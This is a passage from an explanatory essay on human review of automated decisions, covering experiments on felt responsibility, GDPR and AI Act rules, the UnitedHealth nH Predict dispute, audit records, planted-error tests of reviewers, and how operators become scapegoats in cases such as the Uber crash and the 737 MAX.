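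The agency could hire more people, make the files quicker to read, or review fewer cases. If 2,000 of the 10,000 claims are refused and the reviewer spends ten minutes on each of those and sees no others, the work takes about 44 days. Nobody will have reviewed the other 8,000, and the agency has to answer for those itself.

### An experiment with drones

A reviewer with plenty of time may still have no real choice. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how responsible people feel when a support system takes their choices away.

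The 274 participants, recruited online, each watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone flying itself and could see readings such as its battery level and the wind speed. In every video the drone got into trouble, for instance when its camera failed or it came too close to an obstacle. A sound warned the participant after 30 seconds. Ten seconds later the video disappeared and six possible actions appeared, such as flying higher or landing immediately. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

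A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could select all six actions, four, two or only one. In each of the first nine flights, only one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it available. In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

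People with only one available action made the fastest and most accurate decisions. They also felt least responsible for the crash, and felt less strongly that they had caused it or could have foreseen it. Faas and colleagues found no significant differences in felt responsibility or accuracy among the groups with two, four and six actions. Participants rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2% of decisions.

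Participants' views of the developer's responsibility didn't differ significantly between the groups. It is less clear whether people with only one option blamed the AI differently, because the abstract reports no change but the results include a significant difference.

The experiment illustrates how the quality purpose and the accountability purpose can conflict. Leaving the operator with one button would save the most drones, but she would need at least two to feel responsible for the flight, and more drones would then crash. No group had both the highest accuracy and a full sense of responsibility.

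However, the gain in accuracy was built into the design. The AI was never wrong in the nine flights that counted, so a person with one option could at best match it, and would do worse by rejecting its choice. If the AI had sometimes greyed out the right action, the same restriction would have forced people into mistakes. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether restricting reviewers generally improves decisions. It is better evidence of what happens when a system is so good that restricting them would help.

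The study also has the usual limits of laboratory work. Most participants presumably had little experience with drones, no real drone crashed, and nobody faced consequences. Faas and colleagues didn't ask about the company that would employ such an operator, often the party we most want to hold responsible.

Faas and colleagues measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were, and this is the study's most important limit. No action could have saved the drone on the tenth flight, so a participant with six buttons had no more control over the crash than a participant with one and, by the usual conditions for blame, deserved no more of it. But she felt more responsible, presumably because she had chosen something. An employer could exploit this by giving a reviewer several options that make no difference. Faas and colleagues recognise the danger, and agree with Sterz and colleagues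 that oversight based on such "pseudo-choices" shouldn't satisfy the law.

Removing choice may have other drawbacks. In *Give Me a Choice*, a companion paper on the same experiment, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) found that people with one option felt less autonomous and thought their task less meaningful than those with a choice, and that the gap grew over the ten flights. Among those who had a choice, people who felt more autonomous also decided more accurately, though they may have felt that way because they were doing well.

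Faas and colleagues also cite a case study of loan officers who had to enter data into an AI system and pass on its decisions to applicants. The officers started manipulating the data to influence the result. This gave them back some control, but none of them could have explained to an applicant or an auditor how they had used that control.

### Where the person comes into the process

The drone operators joined at the end, after the AI had narrowed down the choices. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue that when and how often a system asks for human input matters a great deal. They borrow an idea from the theory of computation called an oracle machine, which is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue with the answer. In their analysis, the outside source is a person.

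Let *x* be the case, *g* what the program computes before the person is involved, and *f* the person's answer to what she sees. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three designs.

- Trivial monitoring: the result is *g*(*x*), and the person can only let it through or stop it.
- Endpoint action: the result is *f*(*g*(*x*)). The program does its work and hands over to the person, whose answer is final.
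- Involved interaction: the program asks a question and gets the answer *a*₁ = *f*(*g*₁(*x*)). It uses this to work out its next question, gets *a*₂ = *f*(*g*₂(*x*, *a*₁)), and so on until it reaches a result.

A question to the reviewer counts only if her answer can change which results are possible. If she answers twenty questions and the program refuses the claim whatever she says, the design is still trivial monitoring.

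A program that plans a car journey can involve the driver in three ways. In trivial monitoring, it offers her one route to accept or reject. In an endpoint action, it offers several to choose from. In an involved interaction, it also asks about her preferences, such as when she wants to leave and how often she likes to stop. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish more than a million routes, too many for any driver to choose from sensibly in a list. The drone operator with one button was doing trivial monitoring, while the operators with more buttons performed an endpoint action.

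Chiodo and colleagues claim an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing responsibility for it. In an endpoint action, the person's contribution is easy to identify because she gave the final answer, but everything before that may be opaque. In an involved interaction, each question reveals something about what the program is doing, so the decision is easier to explain. But the longer the chain of questions and answers, the harder it is to tell which of them led to the harm.

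The paper defines the three designs precisely, but it supports the trade-off only with an informal argument about what people could work out afterwards. An agency that kept every answer the reviewer gave could run the program again with one of them changed. If the claimant keeps his benefit when her answer is changed to say that the address was out of date, we know that her original answer mattered.

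This doesn't always work, because a different first answer may lead the program to ask questions that the reviewer never saw, and we can only guess how she would have answered them. So the trade-off is a difficulty with long exchanges, but good records can reduce it.

Attribution can also be clear without being fair. When a reviewer confirms a 97% match, anyone can see what she contributed, but not whether she knew enough to deserve blame. Chiodo and colleagues worry about scapegoats, and oppose making the person bear all the liability in any of the three designs. They prefer designs that involve the person more because these give the person a better chance of noticing that something is wrong.

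### When the law counts a person as involved

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only "solely" automated decisions, so a company can avoid it by putting a person in the process. Regulators and courts have therefore had to say how much that person must do.

Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that the European data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful, so a decision still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer approves every score. In its 2019 summary of its own and the European guidance, the ICO said that reviewers must weigh up the recommendation and have the "authority and competence" to go against it. Authority corresponds to causal power, and competence is part of epistemic access.

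In its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. According to Rijo, the ruling brought credit bureaus as well as lenders under Article 22.

The ruling makes sense as a matter of accountability. If only the lender's rejection counted as the decision, a rejected applicant could question only the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Treating the score itself as a decision lets her question SCHUFA. But the Court didn't say how strongly a lender has to draw on the score for the ruling to apply. A bank that rejects nine in ten applicants with a low score probably draws strongly on it, but it is harder to say whether a bank that rejects six in ten does.

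In a later case, in February 2025, the Court held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. If they object that this would reveal trade secrets, they must submit that claim to an authority or a court rather than refuse on their own. If an agency must be able to give the claimant this explanation, it has no good reason to keep it from the reviewer.

The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and a related duty to inform people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case concerned systems that suspended or deactivated drivers' accounts between 2020 and 2022. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber will appeal, and that the company says it ended these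 practices years ago and now has people review suspensions. If those reviewers lack time or authority, Uber could face the same accusation again.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This definition has applied since 5 February 2026. The Act also added the same wording to the separate rules for law enforcement, which appear in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018).

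Under the ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026), the reviewer should consider the decision while she can still affect the result, and have the discretion and authority to change it. She should also have the training to understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. She must do all this for every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. Helping to design the system doesn't count either, because that happens long before anybody's case comes up.

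The draft was open for consultation until 29 May. The ICO expected to publish a final version in the summer, ahead of a statutory code that probably won't take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The ICO (2026) announced that it was due to become the Information Commission on 30 September.

Most of the employers in the ICO's findings on recruitment thought they were using software only to support decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose whom to take further. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager who sees each applicant marked red, amber or green. She was trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards these rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked on each one.

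So the same manager can treat two applicants for the same job differently. She carefully considers the successful applicant, who has little reason to question the decision. The rejected applicant is much more likely to want an explanation, which the manager can't give because she hardly looked at the application.

The ICO lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in every decision or automate openly with safeguards. These include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention. UK law now allows most significant decisions to be automated on those terms, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. For an employer with thousands of applicants, the open approach may well be more honest. A rejected applicant who believes that a manager read her application, when software made the decision, may not ask for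 a person to review it.

None of these tests was designed to settle whether we can fairly blame the reviewer. The ICO's criteria cover causal power and epistemic access quite well, but they barely address exhaustion or targets that discourage overrides. A reviewer could meet all of them on Monday and be too exhausted to judge anything by Friday. Companies also have an incentive to claim that a reviewer's involvement is meaningful, because meaningful involvement frees them from the rules on automated decisions. The same claim makes the reviewer look responsible, so the agency shouldn't be able to make it without passing the inspector's checks.

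### Staff who had to stay close to the estimate

A dispute about American health insurance shows how a qualified reviewer can lose the means to answer. The insurer UnitedHealth used nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth, to estimate how many days older patients would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The tool compared each patient with earlier ones.

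In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in the health news outlet STAT that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the tool's estimate. Their report drew on internal documents and former employees. The same month, families of patients sued the company in federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*), alleging that it disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from the estimates. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was only a guide to the care a patient might need, and that it based coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

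If the reporting is right, the staff had very little causal power. One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. Even if managers measured the target over a whole caseload, 20 patients with 20-day estimates would total 400 days, with a margin of four days. An employee who gave one patient an extra week would miss the target unless other patients went home early.

The employees' epistemic access was probably better. Some of them were trained clinicians, who could have recognised that a patient still couldn't climb the stairs at home. Patients had less access, according to the complaint, which alleged that staff refused to share the tool's reports because they were proprietary. There is no evidence about the employees' self-control. As for intentions, a target like this sets an employee's interest in keeping her job against the patient's interest in staying, whatever she privately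 thinks is right.

So the arrangement seems to give staff too little causal power and a strong reason to neglect their own judgement. It would be an example of what Gaube and colleagues warn against, oversight that gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". As with the rule about 95% matches, the managers who set the target are better candidates for blame than the staff who followed it. A doctor who signed a denial might also deserve blame, if he was free to refuse and had time to read the records.

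The complaint also alleged that patients won more than 90% of their appeals. That figure isn't the tool's error rate, though many people have repeated it as one. According to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, or two in every 1,000 denials, and those patients probably had unusually strong cases. The figure does suggest that somebody who looked at a case properly often reached a different conclusion, which is what we would expect if the staff hadn't been free to reach one themselves.

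In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but he let the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the court can examine whether they did. If the case gets that far, the targets will be more useful evidence than the names on the denial letters.

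## Keeping a record that shows who decided what

The public learned of UnitedHealth's alleged targets from reporters, who had heard from former employees and obtained internal documents. A patient with only a denial letter might have known a person's name, but had no way to find out what that person had been free to decide. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires that people outside the organisation can see that somebody made a decision, who made it, on what grounds they made it, and where to challenge it.

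Many organisations can't show who decided what. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. According to the article, better evidence would show who the reviewer is, what she may decide, what should make her intervene, whom she can turn to, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

### What the record should hold

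In the disabled man's case, a minimal log would contain only a time, the reviewer's staff number and the word "confirmed", and a tribunal would need much more than that.

| Entry | Question it answers | In the man's case |
|---|---|---|
| The system's output and the data behind it | What did the system recommend, and from what? | A 97% match, without dates of birth |
| The system's version and settings | Can anyone repeat the calculation? | That day's version, set to tolerate small differences |
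| What the reviewer saw | Could she have known something was wrong? | A name and a percentage |
| Time spent | Did she have a chance to look? | 30 seconds |
| Agreement or override | Did she follow the system? | She confirmed the match |
| Her reasons | On what grounds did she decide? | None |
| Who set the thresholds and targets, and when | Who else shaped the result? | The manager who made reviewers confirm everything above 95% |
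| Where to complain | Who can reopen the case? | An appeals officer |

The thresholds and targets are easy to forget because the manager set them long before the man's case came up. If the record leaves them out, it shows only one human action, the reviewer's click.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss many of the failures that arise between people and AI systems. It proposes also recording when authority passes between person and system, when oversight takes place, who owns the final decision, and how the system's declared role compares with its observed one. The last of these would be useful at the agency, which might call its program advisory even though it settles every case above 95%. The paper illustrates the scheme with an invented hiring process and Air Canada's chatbot, so how well it would work in a busy office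 is not yet known.

The length of time a file was open can show that a reviewer didn't read it, but can't show that she did, because a file open for 20 minutes may have been open over lunch. Her reasons are most useful if she writes them when she decides, because after a complaint she may sincerely remember reasons she never had. A specific reason such as "the employer confirmed the dates by phone" gives a tribunal something to check, while a ready-made sentence such as "I have considered all the evidence" doesn't.

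### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires part of this record. Under *Article 12* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and unplanned changes and monitor how the system works in practice.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to name the people who verified a result only if the system does remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. A benefits agency's log could therefore comply without naming the person who reviewed a decision.

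Article 19 makes developers keep these logs. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must also keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Six months is short, given that Jake Moffatt spent months writing to Air Canada before going to a tribunal. An agency should keep the record until nobody can appeal, and longer if a case is in dispute. Data protection law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary, but a possible appeal is a good reason to keep it.

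Like Article 14, these duties don't apply to uses such as benefits and recruitment until December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them, also exempts systems already in use by then, unless somebody significantly changes their design afterwards. Public authorities' systems must still comply by 2 August 2030, but a bank could keep using an old scoring system without these logs as long as nobody significantly redesigns it.

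Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they believe have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for the main elements of the decision and "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" (*Article 86*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal). Austria's social affairs ministry notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court (Sozialministerium, 2025).

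The right applies when the deployer decides "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it can cover decisions a person makes with the system's help. This is an advantage over the GDPR, because an agency may be able to avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by involving a human reviewer.

*AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) describes draft Commission guidelines under which adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. Final guidelines were due by the end of 2026. However, developers may themselves classify a system as lower-risk if it only does something like preparatory work and doesn't materially influence decisions. A developer could try to argue that the reviewer's presence means its system has no such influence.

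It isn't clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The starting date on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page is 2 August 2026. The postponement covers parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed parts include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so an employer might argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that it has nothing to explain. A court could well reject this, but until one does, a job applicant is safer relying on the GDPR where it applies. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an opinion that Article 86 may have a limited effect anyway, because the GDPR has an equivalent right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems.

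### An explanation that didn't match the decision

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, strengthened the GDPR right. A mobile phone company had refused a woman the court called CK a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, the firm told her that it had given equal weight to certain facts about her and sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good. The Vienna court hearing her case saw clear signs that this information was false.

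CK had already won once, in October 2019, when another Austrian court found that the firm hadn't explained its score properly. But the city authority responsible for enforcement refused to enforce that decision. It thought the firm had done enough, even though the firm had told CK nothing more.

CK then went to the Vienna court, which appointed an expert to work out what the firm had to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

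The Court of Justice didn't adopt this list. The firm had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, and CK had to be able to understand the explanation. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step therefore wouldn't be enough. The Court suggested that the firm might tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

An agency needs a good record to give even a short explanation like that. To tell the disabled man that his date of birth would have prevented the match, the agency must run the program again with that one change, using the version and settings from the day of the decision. If it uses the current version, the explanation may not apply to the original decision.

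The man also has no way to check a short explanation. CK could see that something was wrong only because a very good score didn't fit with a refusal. Somebody has to be able to compare the explanation with the full record, even if the claimant receives only a summary.

Trade secrets don't have to prevent this, because an authority or a court can look at the material and decide how much the person may see. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when it would endanger a trade secret. Mondaq expects further questions about when and how firms should consult the authorities, and more work for those authorities. The compromise is sensible but slow. More than five years after CK's first victory, judges were still deciding what she could learn about a €10 phone contract.

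### When a supplier holds the evidence

CK at least knew which firm had calculated her score. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot's IAPP analysis from November 2026, describes decisions that depend on models, data and software from several companies, each of which holds part of the evidence. EU law increasingly makes clear which organisation has to explain such a decision, but that organisation often can't reconstruct it.

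Companies that connect their software to an outside AI service often log its inputs and outputs. According to Piernot, they often don't log the model's version, its instructions, the documents it retrieved, the thresholds, or what other software did to the result afterwards. Suppliers also update and replace their models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

Suppose a benefits agency uses a supplier's language model to summarise medical letters, and one summary leaves out a hospital stay. By the time the claimant appeals, the supplier has replaced the model. If the agency kept only the letter and the summary, it can show that the summary was wrong, but not whether the model missed a page, other software cut the letter short, or someone had changed the instructions. So it doesn't know who should answer for the mistake, or how many other claimants were affected.

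The agency can prevent some of this with a contract that requires the supplier to label every output with the model's version, announce changes in advance and keep detailed logs for as long as claimants can appeal. The supplier should also have to hand over those logs on request and let an auditor see anything it considers secret. These duties should continue after the contract ends, because complaints will still come in.

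A small agency may not have the bargaining power to get such terms from a large technology company. The supplier may also depend on another company's model and not have the evidence itself. If the supplier breaks its promise, the agency may get compensation, but it can't recover a log that no longer exists.

The AI Act helps a little further up the supply chain. Under Article 25(4), companies that supply parts of a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access they will give its developer. The European Parliament and Council added this to the duties that authorities can enforce with fines. But suppliers owe this duty to the developer, so the agency still has to negotiate its own terms.

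The agency can save the exact text it sends, the instructions, the retrieved documents and its own thresholds without anyone's permission. These records would be more sensitive data to protect and wouldn't reveal what happened inside the model, but they would show whether someone had changed the instructions. If a supplier won't even say which version produced a result, the agency probably shouldn't use its product for decisions that could make people lose their homes.

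### When everyone has approved

A complete record can still mislead, because careful and careless people may leave the same entries. Suppose the agency requires four signatures before it stops anyone's payments, and a file shows four approvals and no objections. The file doesn't show how many of the four people checked the decision. If all four check independently and each catches half of the wrong decisions, only one wrong decision in 16 gets past them all. If only one person checks and the others trust her, half of the wrong decisions get through. If everybody assumes that somebody else has checked, all of the wrong decisions get through.

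Override rates can mislead in the same way. If a reviewer handles 45 cases a day from a system that gets 4% wrong, she will have no errors to find on about one day in six (0.96⁴⁵ ≈ 0.16), so we can learn very little about her from a day without overrides. A month without any would be suspicious, because we would expect 36 errors in 900 cases. But the agency can know how many errors to expect only if it has measured the system's error rate separately. And if managers start to expect overrides in 4% of cases, a reviewer can meet that rate by overriding cases she hasn't read.

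The agency can test whether reviewers are really checking by adding cases in which it has deliberately made the system's result wrong, then counting how many each reviewer rejects. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners examine.

Two hypothetical reviewers each receive 900 real cases and 20 planted errors in a month. One reads the files, while the other rejects 4% of cases at random.

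| | Reads the files | Rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides in 900 real cases | 36 (4%) | 36 (4%) |
| The system's 36 errors: how many the reviewer corrects | 27 | About 1 |
| The system's 864 correct results: how many the reviewer reverses | 9 | About 35 |
| Planted errors rejected | 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The agency's ordinary records contain only the override figures, which are identical. The agency can't fill in the next two rows because it doesn't know which of the 900 results were wrong. It does know the right answers to the planted cases, where the difference is obvious.

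Twenty tests are enough to tell these two people apart, since someone who usually catches three-quarters of errors would almost never catch only one of the 20. But they are too few to rank careful reviewers, because the same person could easily catch 12 one month and 18 the next. A reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score, so the agency should include some cases where it knows the system was right.

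Tests that use planted errors have to be fair. Reviewers should know that the agency uses them, but not which cases are tests, and the agency must remove each test case before it can affect a real claimant. The evidence of the error must also be on the reviewer's screen. If one reviewer misses an error that most of her colleagues catch, the agency can reasonably ask her why. If nearly everyone misses it, the agency should question whoever designed the screen or set the pace of work. A reviewer may also notice a planted error but approve the case because her manager has forbidden her to reject it, so the agency has to ask about that before it blames her.

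Planted errors can't expose a bad rule if the people who plant them believe in the rule. Michigan's agency could have tested its investigators with arithmetic mistakes, and they might have caught every one while still averaging people's wages over the quarter. A tribunal or an audit office should write some of the test cases, because it doesn't have to accept the agency's view of what counts as a mistake.

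## Spotting a reviewer who is there to take the blame

When a reviewer misses errors that most of her colleagues catch, it is fair to ask her why. But the agency can also use her mistake to discourage questions about itself, which is the most serious criticism of using human reviewers to keep someone accountable. She is supposed to prevent people from blaming the machine, but if she has little control, the managers and developers who do have it can blame her instead. They may even be less likely to be held responsible than they were without her, because journalists and courts tend to stop looking once they have a culprit.

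### Sponges, crumple zones and sinks

Pilots were in this position long before benefits offices had computers. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) looked at American lawsuits, regulations and accident investigations involving autopilots. As autopilots did more of the flying, newspapers gave them credit, but responsibility stayed mostly with pilots rather than shifting to designers. When a military aircraft crossed the Atlantic under automatic control in 1947 while most of the crew played cards and read, *Time* reported that the equipment was nicknamed "the Brain". Federal rules still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and the courts have mostly agreed.

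In one case, a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet, and the court faulted the pilot partly for not switching on an autopilot that would have corrected for it. In another, a passenger plane flew into a mountain, and the plaintiffs argued that the crew had knocked an unguarded autopilot switch by accident. The manufacturer escaped liability because it had warned of this possibility in its manual. In one of the exceptions, an autopilot malfunction injured a passenger, and a California appeal court required the airline to prove that it couldn't have prevented the accident.

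Because of this pattern, Elish and Hwang called the operator a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the liability for actions that many people and machines contributed to.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes who benefits when a person takes the blame for an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish thinks this is more than ordinary scapegoating because the structure of the system produces it without anyone having to plan it. An autopilot, for example, flies the plane until it reaches a situation it can't handle, then hands over to the pilots. It counts as working properly if it gives them the required time to take control, which is three seconds in cruise and one second near the ground, so any failure after that looks like theirs.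 Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported either figure.

Her main example from aviation is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots made the serious mistake of raising the nose when he should have lowered it. But the nose was soon so high that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever the pilots began to correct the problem, the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. Elish found that American headlines focused on the pilots. In a typical report, CNN explained that the sensors had frozen but didn't mention until the second half of the story that Airbus had already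 known about the problem.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could not see that anything was wrong. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly in the first days after a well-publicised accident, and where an operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it.

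In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for a system that hands decisions to a rule book or a standard procedure, so that nobody can find the source of a mistake and nobody takes the blame. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* illustrates the idea with a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. A guest later arrives to find that no room is ready. The clerk can give her a voucher but can't hire cleaners, and her complaint never reaches the executive. According to The Irish Times (2025), one of Davies's own examples is from 1999, when staff of the airline KLM shredded 440 squirrels at Schiphol airport because they had arrived without the right import papers.

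The same reviewer can illustrate all three ideas. If the man who lost his flat sues and a court makes her pay, she is a liability sponge. If the newspapers call her careless while the agency keeps praising its matching program, she is a moral crumple zone. If she listens sympathetically but can't pass his complaint to anyone who could change the 95% rule, the agency has an accountability sink, even though nothing bad happens to her. The remedies differ, since making the agency pay would relieve her of liability, but the agency could pay for years without anyone reconsidering the rule.

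Davies also proposes a "fundamental law of accountability", which A Working Library quotes: people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. Taken literally, this is too strict, because nobody can undo an air strike, but somebody should still answer for it. The law works better if it covers what a person could have changed at the time, or could change now to prevent the next mistake.

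### Three disasters

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software classified her first as one kind of object and then as another, and its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking for when Uber's software was driving, and Elish cites reporting that this system would probably have stopped the car in time. Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

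Vasquez was looking down shortly before the crash, and a television show was streaming on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been checking work messages. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable, and in 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

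She is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she had a brake pedal and knew that her job was to watch the road. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and it is fair that she had to answer for it. But the NTSB also criticised Uber for assessing the risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the boredom of watching a machine that usually works. Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family, but nobody faced charges for disabling the brakes or removing the second person.

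The navy has a much older tradition of holding one person responsible. On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The helmsman had been struggling to steer and control the speed at once, so the captain ordered another sailor to take over the throttles. The crew made the change on a touch screen and accidentally transferred the steering as well, and the helmsman thought it had failed. The crew then slowed one propeller but not the other, which turned the ship further towards the tanker.

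According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the steering system's backup mode allowed sailors to move control to another station by accident. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, lost some pay and agreed to retire. A chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the steering system also pleaded guilty and lost a rank. He had received at most about an hour of training on it himself.

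Several admirals lost their posts, including the commander of the Seventh Fleet, so people beyond the ship were also held responsible. Sanchez had also accepted a command that is well known to carry this kind of responsibility. The petty officer's punishment is harder to defend, since nobody had taught him what he was supposed to teach. No court tried anyone for designing or buying the touch screens, although the Navy later decided to return to physical throttles.

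Blame for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes eventually moved from the operators to Boeing. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a wrong reading. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. After the first crash, the company pointed to the airline's repairs and to a checklist that the pilots might not have followed. After the second, Sam Graves, a senior Republican on the House transportation committee, said that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

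The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor that MCAS was using, as Boeing's checklist required, but couldn't move the tail by hand at that speed. American and French investigators still thought the crew's handling had contributed to the crash. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

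Boeing dismissed its chief executive, and in 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to its airline customers, to settle a criminal charge. Prosecutors charged only one employee, the technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the revived criminal case against the company at the government's request.

| | Who had control | Early target of blame | Who faced consequences |
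|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Vasquez over the brakes; Uber over the software, staffing and emergency braking | Vasquez | Vasquez, with a conviction and probation; Uber, with a settlement |
| USS John S. McCain | The captain over the bridge; the Navy over training and equipment | The captain and crew | The captain, a petty officer and several admirals |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The pilots, for seconds or minutes; Boeing over the design and the manual | The pilots and the airlines | Boeing, with large payments; its chief executive, who lost his job |

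The pilots in the 737 MAX crashes died and couldn't defend themselves. They were largely cleared by a second crash within five months, flight recorders, investigators from several countries and a congressional committee that could demand Boeing's internal messages. A reviewer in a benefits office can't count on a similar investigation, because the harm she is involved in usually affects one household at a time.

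### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules requiring human oversight encourage such cases. He collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight when governments use algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned two controversial kinds of risk score in the United States, for criminal defendants and for children at risk of neglect.

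He sorted the documents by what they call for. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that a person must keep discretion over the decision. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies ask of them. Restrictions on solely automated decisions, like the GDPR's, are easy to avoid. Requiring human discretion is more substantial, but he cites studies in which people mostly overrode algorithms when they shouldn't have. American judges, for example, often detained defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. Police in London instead trusted a facial recognition system too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were.

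The documents that call for meaningful involvement contain much the same recommendations as the ICO's draft guidance. Green replies that judges already have the authority to disagree with an algorithm and tend to use that authority badly. Explanations meant to help reviewers understand the system can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. In one study, people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its errors. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

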